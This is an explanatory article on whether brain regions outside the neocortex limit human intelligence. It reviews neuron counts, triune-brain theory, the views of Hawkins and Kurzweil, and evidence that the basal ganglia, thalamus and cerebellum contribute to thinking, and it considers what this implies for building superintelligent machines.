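# Is human intelligence limited by the brain outside the neocortex, and what follows for superintelligence?

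## Which parts of the brain are meant, and what is claimed about them?

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that human intelligence comes from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and that the rest of the brain limits it. The best known are Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. If this premise is right, engineers could copy the neocortex, leave out the rest and expect a machine that thinks better than people do. This could lead to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. The approach is harder than it looks, and may fail, if other parts of the brain do some of the thinking or if thinking depends on having a body. A machine of a different design could still be superintelligent, so doubts about the premise do not by themselves settle whether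 superintelligence is possible.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. Superintelligence is one possible outcome. "The singularity" is a looser term that writers use in different ways, usually with an intelligence explosion as the central idea. Embodiment means having a body that senses a world and acts in it. A disembodied system has no physical body, though it may take in images and operate software tools, as many chatbots now do.

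### The neocortex and the parts outside it

The neocortex has six layers of cells and occurs only in mammals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) reports that it makes up 75 to 84% of the human brain by mass or volume, depending on the study, compared with 70 to 73% in chimpanzees and 20 to 48% in small mammals such as mice and shrews. NINDS's *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US government's neurological institute, assigns planning and reasoned argument largely to the frontal lobes, and touch to the parietal lobes, which also support reading and arithmetic. It assigns vision to the occipital lobes at the back of the brain, and hearing and part of memory to the temporal lobes.

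The main parts outside the neocortex, with the jobs that the same primer gives them, are these:

- The hippocampus sends memories to long-term storage and retrieves them when necessary. It is cortex, but it has fewer layers than the neocortex.
- The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells around the thalamus, start movements and combine them. Parkinson's disease affects them.
- The thalamus is a clearinghouse for signals between the spinal cord and the cerebrum (the two large hemispheres that the neocortex covers).
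- The hypothalamus, about the size of a pearl, wakes a person in the morning, releases adrenaline under stress and helps to control emotion.
- The cerebellum, tucked under the back of the cerebrum, coordinates movement and takes part in learned movements such as playing the piano.
- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It helps to control breathing and heart rate, and its uppermost part, the midbrain, controls some reflexes and helps to move the eyes.

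Some of these one-line descriptions are too narrow. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) object to the habit of treating the cerebellum as only an organ of movement, since large parts of it connect to the cortical networks for language and other kinds of thinking.

"Subcortical" is also a misleading term for everything outside the neocortex. The hippocampus is outside the neocortex, but anatomists class it as cortex, even though the Merck Manuals list it as subcortical. "Non-neocortical" is clumsier but avoids this problem. Hawkins and Kurzweil use the popular name "older brain", which implies that these parts evolved before the neocortex. But *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, points out that the common ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a hypothalamus and a pallium, the forerunner of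 the cortex, so on that account neither part of the brain is simply the older one.

### What the neuron counts do and do not measure

The usual figures for how many neurons each part of the brain has come from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who broke down tissue from four men's brains into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, marked the nuclei that belonged to neurons and counted samples. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009), a review by a member of the team, gives a total of about 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, a BioNumbers database entry drawn from the same count, gives the rest of the brain's share as 0.8%, which is under 1 billion neurons.

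| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter under it | 82% | 16 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69 billion | 80% |
| Rest of the brain (basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus, most of the brainstem) | 8% | under 1 billion | 0.8% |

The first row slightly overstates the neocortex's share. Counts of this type usually include the hippocampus with the cortex, and about half of the mass in that row is white matter, the fibres that connect neurons. The cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, makes up 42% of the brain according to BioNumbers.

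The widely cited neuron totals are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four brains only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion, and noted that a later count of five elderly women, by the same method, averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), who had worked on both counts, defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* but recommended using it with caution. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the highest of these is far below the 50 billion or more that Fiez and Stoodley give for the cerebellum, so the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex on any of these estimates.

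The table does not settle how important the neocortex is, because the ranking of brain regions depends on the measure. The cortex has the most mass, and the cerebellum has the most neurons. Chen and Macosko report from recent atlases of the mouse brain that the hypothalamus, the brainstem and their neighbours have a greater variety of cell types than either. Their explanation is that the cortex and cerebellum grow by repeating the same small circuits many times, which adds capacity, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem consist of many specialised groups of cells with separate jobs. A specialised region can be indispensable even with very few neurons. For example, the brainstem circuit for swallowing has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order and keep food out of the airway while the animal breathes.

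A brain's total neuron count can be badly misleading, as elephants show. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The rest of the elephant's brain, including the cortex, had about 6 billion, compared with roughly 17 billion in the same parts of a human brain. The researchers suggest that the enormous cerebellum may be related to specialised sensing and movement.

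Some people are born without a cerebellum and so lack most of the usual number of neurons. Fiez and Stoodley write that every well-studied case showed signs of impaired movement and impaired thinking, such as late walking, slurred speech and delayed language. These people still walk and talk, which nobody would expect of a person born without a brainstem, even though the brainstem has less than a hundredth of the brain's neurons.

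Neuron counts are more informative when comparing the same region across species. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 75, yet the monkey has about four times as many neurons in its cortex, which Herculano-Houzel connects with its much richer behaviour. She argues that the absolute number of neurons is a better guide to a species' abilities than brain size, but warns against applying this to differences between people. Other researchers doubt that it holds even between species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a contribution to a dispute about the brains of fossil animals, describes the evidence that raw neuron counts drive cognitive performance as ambiguous even among primates, the most studied group.

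So anatomy identifies which parts of the brain the argument is about, but it settles very little of the argument. To learn whether a part helps thinking, hinders it or has no effect on it, researchers have to look at what happens when that part changes.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The premise about the neocortex usually arrives in the company of two other ideas, and each of the three needs its own evidence.

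The *limit claim* is that the brain outside the neocortex keeps human intelligence below what the neocortex could otherwise reach. The *separability claim* is that a machine could reproduce what the neocortex contributes to intelligence without reproducing the rest of the brain. The *body claim* is that general intelligence requires a body acting in a world.

None of these claims implies another. Someone could accept only the limit claim, holding that the thalamus passes too little information to the neocortex, that the neocortex can do nothing without a thalamus, and that the neocortex needs signals from somewhere but not necessarily from a body. Someone else could accept only separability, holding that the rest of the brain keeps the heart beating and the lungs working, that this does not limit the neocortex, and that a machine on a server does not need it. A person who accepts only the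 body claim might say that a mind learns what its words and plans are about by acting on things, and that the brainstem and hypothalamus are as much a part of this as the neocortex is. On that view, these parts do not limit intelligence, and an engineer could not leave them out.

The claims can also both be true. If a robot with a learning system modelled on the neocortex and no counterpart to the hypothalamus turned out to be generally intelligent, that would confirm the separability claim without contradicting the body claim.

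Evidence for or against one claim therefore often has no bearing on the others. A disembodied system that reasons well counts against the body claim, but it is not evidence about whether the human brainstem limits the human neocortex. If thinking fails after damage to the thalamus, the human neocortex evidently depends on the thalamus, but it also depends on the heart, which a computer does not need. Such damage is evidence against the separability claim only if the lost part did something that is itself part of intelligence and that a machine could not get in a simpler way.

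The limit claim is also narrower than the statement that human brains have limits, which nobody disputes. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes several limits that lie in the neurons themselves. The brain is 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy at rest. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but speeds the signals up by only about 40%. Thinner axons would save space, but Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons below about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter are too noisy to use, because a single channel that opens by accident can set off a false signal. He thinks the axons in the grey matter of the cortex are already close to that size. These constraints apply inside the neocortex, so freeing it from the rest of the brain would not remove them. A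 machine made of other materials would not have them, so someone can expect machines to surpass human brains and still think the limit claim is false.

### Three readings of "limits"

Even on its own, the limit claim is too vague to test, because a part of the brain could limit intelligence in different ways. This section separates three readings of the claim because they lead to different predictions, though the division is not established in neuroscience.

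One reading is that hunger, fear and habit keep interrupting the neocortex, which could otherwise do better work. If so, removing or quieting the parts of the brain responsible should help, and some patients with damage outside the neocortex should reason better than they did before. Leaving those parts out of a machine would have benefits and no drawbacks.

The bottleneck reading reverses the prediction about removal. A bottleneck is a stage that a process must pass through and whose capacity limits the whole process. If the thalamus or the basal ganglia were such a stage, removing it should destroy thinking, and widening it should help. Only the effect of widening would distinguish a bottleneck from other necessary parts, because removing any necessary part stops a machine, even if that part has capacity to spare. A patient's loss of thinking after an injury therefore shows that the damaged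 part was necessary, but not that it was narrow. Widening is much harder to carry out in a human brain. An engineer who believed in the bottleneck would also have to build a counterpart of the narrow stage with more capacity, which fits poorly with the hope of copying the neocortex alone.

The third possibility is that the older parts only set goals. They make food, safety and company attractive, and the neocortex works out how to get them. Changing these parts would then change what people use their ability for, but not the ability itself. For example, a gifted mathematician who would rather play cards proves few theorems, but she is no less talented. This possibility is hard to test because a person who wants nothing won't try, and an ordinary test can't distinguish that from inability. A fair experiment has to hold motivation steady or measure it separately. If this view is right, a machine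 without these parts would lose no ability, but its goals would have to come from somewhere else.

Different readings can be true of different structures. For example, the hypothalamus might set goals, the thalamus might be a bottleneck, and the cerebellum might limit nothing. Evidence about one would not apply to the others.

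## Who says the older brain holds the neocortex back, and on what grounds?

Many writers have blamed the older parts of the brain for bad behaviour, but far fewer have claimed that those parts make people less intelligent than the neocortex would otherwise allow. The novelist and journalist Arthur Koestler came closest to claiming this, in the 1970s. Hawkins and Kurzweil also contrast an old brain with a new one, but they are mostly interested in how the neocortex works and whether a machine could work the same way.

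### MacLean's three brains

Paul MacLean, a physician who ran a brain research laboratory at the US National Institute of Mental Health, is the source of the popular idea that people have a "lizard brain". He formulated the theory in 1959 and named it the "triune brain" in the early 1970s, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*. In *Evolution of the Psychencephalon* (1982), he described three brains in one skull. The oldest, which he thought people had inherited from reptiles, consists mainly of the basal ganglia. The limbic system surrounds it and is made up of a border of older cortex and the structures linked to it. He associated this second brain with early mammals and with emotion. The neocortex came last and provides language. He thought these three "mentalities" jointly direct human behaviour.

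MacLean's evidence came partly from animals with brain damage. In the green anole, a small lizard, each eye sends its signals almost entirely to the opposite half of the brain. MacLean and his colleagues damaged the supposed reptilian brain on one side only, then covered one eye at a time. A lizard that saw a rival with the eye leading to the damaged side took no interest, although it could still climb and catch crickets. When it saw the rival with the other eye, it gave the full threat display. The group also prevented the neocortex from developing in newborn hamsters, which grew up to mate, raise young and follow the usual hamster routines. Hamsters that also lacked part of the limbic cortex did not play, and the females were worse mothers.

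These experiments show that the older parts can control much of an animal's behavior without a neocortex. MacLean's team did not test whether a neocortex would do better with less interference from those parts, as the claim that they hold it back requires.

MacLean did raise one worry about thinking, based on people with epilepsy in the limbic system, some of whom have a sudden feeling of discovery or certainty as a seizure begins. He suspected that the ordinary feeling that an idea is true comes from the same "primitive" mind, which may be good enough for judging food or a mate, and he asked whether anyone should rely on it to judge theories. If he was right, the older brain could make people believe bad ideas, but this would not show that it stops them from having good ones. MacLean also thought the neocortex benefits from its connections to the older parts. He traced conscience and the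 ability to plan for other people's needs to the links between the frontal lobes, the limbic system and the signals that reach the brain from the internal organs.

### Koestler's brake and Sagan's dragons

Koestler used the contrast to explain war and massacre. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) he argued that humans have an inborn streak of paranoia, which he attributed to a mismatch between the neocortex and the limbic system. According to Time's *Request for Survival*, he called the condition "schizophysiology" and asked scientists to develop a drug to treat it. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books could find no real connection between this remedy and the science Koestler cited for it, and observed that a stiff drink already proves that chemistry can calm the nerves. Koestler's claim in the book is about violence and madness, and a species could be murderous and still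 be as intelligent as its neocortex allows.

Koestler went further in *Janus* (1978). In a passage that another reviewer quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the older part of the brain had "acted as a brake on" the newer one. No other writer discussed here comes closer to stating the limit claim plainly. But Koestler then complained that the new brain's potential could show itself only in the service of archaic, emotional beliefs. That complaint is about what people use their intelligence for, so it fits the idea that the older parts reduce ability no better than the idea that they set goals.

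Koestler's evidence also concerns conduct: human sacrifice, the killing of infants and other humans, the split between reason and emotion, and the failure of morals to improve as fast as technology. The last item fits poorly with the view that the older brain holds intelligence back, because technology is a product of intelligence.

The reviewer of *Janus* also disputed the biology, pointing out that animals from lions to langur monkeys kill infants of their own species, so killing our own kind does not mark humans out as defective. Koestler had argued that the neocortex grew so explosively over the last half million years that it never became properly integrated with the parts beneath it. The reviewer replied that the fossils showed no such acceleration. Some of his dates are now outdated (he put the appearance of *Homo sapiens* at about 50,000 years ago), but rapid growth alone would not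 have proved Koestler's point, because a part of the brain can grow quickly and still work well with the parts around it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan did more than anyone to make the triune brain famous. He heard MacLean speak at a conference in 1971 and built much of *The Dragons of Eden* (1977) on the theory. Kirkus Reviews summarised his version as an old reptilian layer for aggression, ritual and territory, a limbic layer for the passions and a rational neocortex on top, and warned that this was "by no means accepted canon". In a harsher review, *Psycho-Physiology* in Commentary, a psychologist pointed out that the threefold scheme leaves out the cerebellum and that the fivefold division he had learned in his anatomy course was no less convincing.

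He thought the theory attracted Sagan because it seemed to explain why people have conflicting motives. But people knew about conflicting motives long before they knew any anatomy, and no one can tell from wanting two things at once which part of the brain each wish comes from. Sagan's view, as this reviewer describes it, is that people are less rational than they think and that some of their psychology suits a world that no longer exists. Both could be true of someone whose older brain does not limit their best reasoning.

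### Does the neocortex repeat one circuit?

The writers on AI had a separate reason to single out the neocortex. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that all of it works on the same principle. Hawkins explains the idea in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Jeff Hawkins*. The human neocortex is a sheet about the size of a dinner napkin and two and a half millimetres thick, and it looks much the same everywhere under a microscope. On this account, evolution enlarged it by making more copies of one complicated circuit, and an area handles sight or hearing depending on whether its signals come from the eyes or the ears.

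If the proposal is right, a piece of neocortex that receives different signals should take on a different job. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tried this with very young ferrets, operating on them so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, and went on from there to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex took on visual functions, and its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Hawkins also cites people blind from birth, whose visual cortex takes on other work.

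This is good evidence that the signals an area receives help determine what it does, but weaker evidence that the areas were interchangeable to begin with. The visual map in the ferrets' auditory cortex was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, which suggests that the tissue had some properties of its own. The experiment also replaced one sense with another, so it doesn't show whether an area for hearing could perform the functions of the frontal lobes.

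Anatomy is also evidence against complete uniformity. The fourth of the six layers, where many signals from the thalamus arrive, is thick in the main visual area and hard to make out in the motor cortex. Hawkins accepts such variations but considers the evidence for a common circuit "overwhelming". He admits that some scientists find the idea hard to believe. The evidence better fits a moderate version, in which a basic arrangement recurs across the neocortex with local changes that may greatly affect what each area can do.

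Even the moderate version would help an engineer. Someone who understood one repeating circuit would understand much of the neocortex, whereas Hawkins describes the older parts as many small pieces that each evolved for a specific purpose. This makes the separability claim more plausible, but it doesn't support the limit claim, because a uniform neocortex could work well with the rest of the brain. Repetition also isn't unique to the neocortex. Chen and Macosko explained in their review that the cerebellum, which Hawkins counts among the old parts, also grew by repeating small circuits.

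### Hawkins's thousand brains

Hawkins's thousand brains theory is an account of what the repeated circuit does. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In a later Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compares the neocortex to about 150,000 grains of rice stacked side by side. Each grain represents a column, a narrow piece of cortex running through the thickness of the sheet, and he thinks each column learns complete models of objects on its own. A person's knowledge of a coffee cup would then be spread over thousands of columns, with some columns modeling how the cup looks and others how it feels.

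The columns build these models with reference frames. A reference frame is a set of coordinates attached to an object, which lets a column record where each feature lies. Hawkins compares it to an architect's computer model of a house, which stores the position of every part and so can show the view from any point. A column with such a model can predict what the person will sense after the next movement. If someone twists a bottle cap and it turns the wrong way, the prediction fails, the person pays attention and the model changes.

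A single column often has too little information to identify an object. One fingertip on a smooth curve might be touching a cup, a bowl or a lamp. Hawkins proposes that the columns vote, using long-range connections to compare possible objects and settle on the one that fits all their inputs. He believes people are conscious only of the result, which would explain why a bottle appears to stay still even though the eyes move about three times a second and send the brain a new picture each time.

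Fridman introduced his first interview with Hawkins by noting that critics say the theory lacks a body of empirical evidence. Hawkins said in the interview that most people would disagree with him about how far along the science is.

Hawkins's theory discusses the old brain mainly as a contrast to the neocortex. The opening chapter of *A Thousand Brains* is titled "Old Brain—New Brain". In the first interview, Hawkins assigns breathing, heart rate, walking, running and the emotions to the old parts, and perception, language, mathematics and engineering to the new one. This division of labour does not imply that the old parts make the neocortex work less well. He says that people are smarter when their model of the world is more sophisticated, which attributes differences in intelligence between people to what they have learned.

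Hawkins makes a version of the separability claim. He thinks the quickest way to intelligent machines is to find out which of the brain's principles are necessary and leave out the others, and he expects such machines to lack the drives of the older parts. But he qualifies this. He describes the parts of the brain most associated with intelligence as "mostly the neocortex, but some other parts too", and he says that nobody can understand the neocortex in complete isolation, though a researcher can understand much of it with only a few connections to the old parts.

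Hawkins also comes close to the body claim, because he says that people have to learn their models through movement. To learn a new house, for example, a person walks from room to room and opens the doors. But he grants that people can learn things from a book, and another of his examples is learning a smartphone app by touching it and watching what happens. A program with no physical body could explore an app in much the same way. So Hawkins requires only that a learner can act and observe the results, which is less than the body claim requires.

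### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers and their critics

Kurzweil's theory in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) is simpler. According to The American Conservative's *Never Mind Humanity*, it starts from the premise that the basic function of the mammalian brain is to recognise patterns. Kurzweil describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, all built in the same way, in which each level works on the results of the level below. In reading, for instance, low levels would pick out the strokes of a letter, higher levels the letters and then the words, and still higher levels the meaning. Like Hawkins, Kurzweil proposes a repeated unit, but Hawkins's columns each model whole objects and then vote, while Kurzweil's recognisers each handle a small piece and pass it upwards.

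The neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed Kurzweil's book for *Science* in 2013. In his summary, quoted at length in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, Kurzweil's new brain is clever, learns flexibly and controls the old brain's impulses towards food, sex and aggression. Koestler thought almost the reverse, that the neocortex had too little control over the older parts. If the neocortex is in charge, the older parts may be a nuisance, but there is no obvious reason to think that they limit what it can do.

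Kurzweil also plans to extend the neocortex with computers, a plan he still held in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). This implies that he considers the human neocortex too small. That limit is in the neocortex itself, so a person with no hunger or fear would have it too. The claim he makes clearly is that the neocortex's work can be separated from the rest of the brain and the body, since his aim in working out how the neocortex recognises patterns was to build machines that do the same. The body has no special role in his theory.

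Koch thought Kurzweil did not know enough neuroscience for the job. He accused him of mistaking the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, for cortex, and of confusing two kinds of nerve fibre. A theory can be right despite such embarrassing errors. Koch also complained that Kurzweil misrepresents what the basal ganglia contribute to cognition. This is more serious for separability because, if he is right, a machine modelled on the neocortex alone might be missing part of the thinking.

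Koch also objected that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell with elaborate rules for how they connect, and are nothing like a heap of identical LEGO bricks. This is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's theory than for Mountcastle's. A circuit can contain many cell types and still recur across the cortex in much the same form, but Kurzweil needs the recurring unit to be simple enough for engineers to copy soon.

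In another part of the review quoted by Vice, Koch objected that Kurzweil denies higher mental abilities to birds, insects, and octopuses and their relatives, none of which have a neocortex. Clever birds are a problem for the view that only a neocortex can produce intelligence, and Kurzweil had called his model the only possible one. They are much less of a problem for building an intelligent machine, since they suggest that more than one design will work.

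Koch also called it "complete bosh" that anyone would soon explain the human brain's 100 billion or so neurons with Kurzweil's chosen method, hierarchical hidden Markov models. These statistical models infer a layered sequence of hidden causes from a signal, such as the words behind a stretch of sound. Koch pointed out that neuroscientists could not yet explain the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. This is a strong argument against Kurzweil's timetable for understanding the brain, but it doesn't rule out building something intelligent without that understanding.

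Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, wrote in *The New Yorker* that Kurzweil, who had made his name with products such as speech recognition software, had promised to reverse engineer the brain but had instead reverse engineered his own companies' computer systems. *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012), a blog post, reproduces the passage. If Marcus was right, the likeness between those systems and Kurzweil's model of the neocortex is no evidence that the brain works this way, because Kurzweil based the model on the systems. The software's success would then be due to good engineering and would not support his theory of the neocortex.

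### What is left without the evolutionary story

The story that evolution laid a thinking brain over a reptile's is wrong. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the basal ganglia, MacLean's reptilian core, already existed in the earliest jawed fish, so they did not begin with reptiles. The McGill Office for Science and Society adds that reptiles have a limbic system too, and that the neocortex is a modified version of a structure reptiles also have. Its article borrows a comparison from a research paper, likening the neocortex to an elephant's trunk, which is a longer snout and not a new one placed on top of the old. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) likewise argued that brains did not evolve by adding layers. Neurobiologists have known this since the 1990s, but a survey of 20 introductory psychology textbooks found that most that covered brain evolution still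 taught the layered version.

This weakens Koestler's argument most. He expected the neocortex and the older parts to work badly together because he thought the neocortex had appeared suddenly on top of them. If the parts changed together over hundreds of millions of years, there is no reason to presume that they fit badly, and anyone who thinks they do has to show it in living brains. The parts also don't divide the work neatly, since other areas besides the limbic system are involved in emotion, and the limbic system has other functions.

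Much of what Hawkins and Kurzweil say does not depend on the brain's evolutionary history. The neocortex may repeat a circuit regardless of what it evolved from, and that origin does not determine whether a machine could copy the circuit. The distinction between inborn drives and learned knowledge does not depend on that history either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into parts that learn within a lifetime and parts that supply innate drives, and his division does not require either group to be older.

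The usual evolutionary argument that the older brain limits the neocortex fails, but the claim could still be true, because we can't infer a brain part's capacity from its age. The thalamus could be a bottleneck even if it evolved alongside the cortex, and the basal ganglia could be useful for reasoning even though fish had them before mammals did.

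## Do parts outside the neocortex take part in thinking?

They do, and one of the best-studied examples is the selection of what to hold in memory. Suppose someone sees a 7 and has to remember it, then sees a 4 and has to ignore it. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, can hold the 7 by continuing to fire after it has left the screen. In most models of this process, the basal ganglia and the thalamus let the 7 into memory and keep the 4 out.

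### How the basal ganglia let one digit in and keep the next out

Signals travel in loops from the neocortex to the basal ganglia, then to the thalamus, and back to the neocortex. Several of these loops run side by side, some through the areas that control movement and others through the prefrontal cortex. In the prefrontal loops, the basal ganglia act as a gate on working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes the gate as a way to balance keeping the store up to date with keeping out irrelevant information.

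With the two digits, the loop works like this:

1. The neocortex sends signals about the digit and the instructions to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of their input.
2. The output cells of the basal ganglia normally fire all the time and inhibit the thalamus. While they do so the gate is closed, and the prefrontal cortex keeps whatever it already holds.
3. When the 7 appears, "Go" cells in the striatum fire. They inhibit the output cells, which then stop inhibiting the thalamus.
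4. The thalamus excites a patch of prefrontal cortex, which takes in the 7 and holds it.
5. When the 4 appears, "NoGo" cells in the striatum keep the output cells firing. The thalamus stays quiet and the 7 stays in place.

In this scheme the basal ganglia never store the digit. They control when the prefrontal cortex replaces what it is holding.

Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank turned this idea into a computer model in *Making working memory work* (2006). They objected that earlier theories said the prefrontal cortex controls what is remembered but did not explain how. In their model, the gate learns from experience. Dopamine from the midbrain rises when outcomes are better than expected, which strengthens the Go signals that led to them, and falls when outcomes are worse, which strengthens the NoGo signals.

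They tested the model on a harder version of the digit problem. The model receives a series of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, the model must look for an A followed by an X. If the last digit was 2, it must look for a B followed by a Y. It has to keep the digit in memory while the letters change, so a single gate for the whole prefrontal cortex would not work. The model therefore has many separate patches, each with its own gate.

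Other researchers have modelled the same loop differently. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*, a review, compares five models of working memory. In four of them the basal ganglia act as a gate, and in the fifth the signal that maintains the memory passes through the basal ganglia. The prefrontal cortex doesn't manage working memory on its own in any of the five, though the review notes that the anatomy in these models is not very detailed.

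Some patients with damage to the basal ganglia can still reason but seem to think little unless prompted. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three people who had recovered from toxic brain injuries but still had damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus, which contains many of the basal ganglia's output cells. They moved almost normally and their intellect was normal on testing, but they did very little unless somebody prompted them. Laplane and Dubois (2001) described the condition as a syndrome in *Auto-Activation Deficit*. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds are empty, yet they can answer questions and solve problems when someone else sets them.

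These patients have too few thoughts, which the simple version of the gate doesn't predict. Its output cells keep the gate closed, so losing them should leave it open and let in every distraction. The patients' normal test results show that a person can reason with badly damaged basal ganglia, but because the damage was partial, they don't show that a person could reason with no basal ganglia at all. The patients mainly lost the ability to start thinking without help. Whether that is a loss of intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes finding problems to work on as well as solving those that other people provide.

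### What the higher-order thalamus adds

Parts of the thalamus relay signals from the senses to the neocortex. Other parts, called the higher-order thalamus, get their main input from the neocortex itself and send signals on to other cortical areas or back to the same ones. *How deep is the brain?* (Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru, 2023) cites evidence that sustained activity in the prefrontal cortex depends on the mediodorsal nucleus, which is part of the higher-order thalamus. If so, the prefrontal cortex needs the thalamus both to receive a number such as 7 and to keep holding it.

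The thalamus may also influence what people notice. Zepeng Fang and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, with five patients who had electrodes deep in their brains because of severe headaches. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*, the researchers flashed an icon onto a screen and made it just hard enough to see that the patients noticed it about half the time. The patients moved their eyes one way if they had seen it and another way if they had not. The researchers matched the eye movements between seen and unseen trials so that they would not mistake brain activity from reporting the icon for activity from seeing it.

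On trials where patients saw the icon, two groups of higher-order nuclei, the intralaminar and the medial, responded earlier and more strongly than the prefrontal cortex, according to the summary from Beijing Normal University, where some of the team work. A slow rhythm in these nuclei also set the timing of activity they shared with the prefrontal cortex. The researchers concluded that the nuclei act as a gate, driving activity in the prefrontal cortex when a person becomes conscious of something.

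That conclusion goes further than the timing can support, because one signal can come before another without causing it. Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, told Scientific American that the task might have measured attention to the icon instead of awareness of it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* also points out that recordings of this kind are still relatively rare. But an earlier study with six patients, *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*, had similar findings. Activity in both the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex predicted whether a person would do well at detecting a visual target, and the influence of the prefrontal cortex ran through the thalamus.

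Researchers can test for cause more directly by changing the activity of the thalamus. Pantis, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation*, passed rapid electrical pulses into the middle of the thalamus in 12 people with epilepsy, and 11 reported a change in what they were experiencing. Most of the changes were emotions or feelings in the body, often unpleasant, so the study shows that the thalamus can alter experience but not that it selects what a person sees. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* reports that focused ultrasound aimed at the lower front part of the thalamus enhanced object recognition in healthy volunteers while they looked for faint images.

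Noticing an icon is also very different from solving a problem. Fang's team itself credits the cortex with the richness of human experience, according to The Psychologist.

Strokes show more clearly that damage to the thalamus can impair thinking. In some people a single small artery supplies the inner thalamus on both sides, so one clot can damage both halves. Jeremy Schmahmann, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, described the results in *Vascular Syndromes of the Thalamus* (2003). These patients are often extremely drowsy or even unconscious at first, and after they wake up many have great trouble learning anything new. Damage nearer the front of the thalamus can impair planning and, on the left side, language. Drowsiness impairs anyone's reasoning, so it is weak evidence that the thalamus takes part in thinking. The problems with memory, planning and language are better evidence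 because they can last after the patient is alert again.

### Language in the cerebellum

The main theory of the cerebellum's role in movement is that it makes predictions. When someone reaches for a cup, it estimates where the hand will be before sensory feedback arrives. The same kind of prediction could be useful for language, because listeners and readers constantly anticipate the next word. *Right Lateral Cerebellum Represents Linguistic Predictability* (Lesage, Hansen and Miall, 2017) found that activity in the outer part of the right cerebellum tracked how predictable sentences were as volunteers read them. The researchers had matched the sentences for other linguistic features and for working memory load.

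The cerebellum also seems to process the meaning of language more than its sound. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* used the meaning of what people were hearing or reading to predict activity in each small piece of their brains. In the cerebellum, meaning predicted activity better than parts of speech or the movements needed to speak the words did. The researchers also found no area there that corresponds to the auditory cortex. They warn that the cerebellum uses energy differently from the cortex, which makes scans of it harder to interpret.

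Each half of the cerebellum connects mainly with the opposite half of the neocortex. Most people process language mainly on the left side of the neocortex and the right side of the cerebellum. Many researchers therefore think that the function of each half of the cerebellum is determined by the opposite half of the neocortex. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a team that includes Evelina Fedorenko of MIT, tested this idea in two people with very unusual brains.

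One of them, EG, is a woman who lacks most of her left temporal lobe, probably from birth, and processes language on the right side of her neocortex. Language processing in her cerebellum had also switched sides, as the usual view predicts, and the left side responded to language more strongly than it did in 73 of 74 other adults. But the right side of her cerebellum had an area that responded much more to sentences than to nonsense words and did not respond in the same way to a hard memory task without language. This area could not have acquired its role from language areas on the opposite side of her neocortex, because there are none there.

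The other person, C1, was a 14-year-old girl born without any left hemisphere. When she listened to stories, the right side of her cerebellum responded in a pattern much like other people's.

These results suggest that the cerebellum doesn't simply inherit its language areas from the opposite side of the neocortex. But the sample is only two people, and both had an intact right hemisphere that could have influenced the cerebellum by a less direct route. C1's scan also compared stories with a resting baseline, so it separates language from hearing less well than EG's did. Activity on a scan doesn't prove that the cerebellum helped either person understand anything, and Wang and colleagues say they have no evidence of a causal contribution in these two cases.

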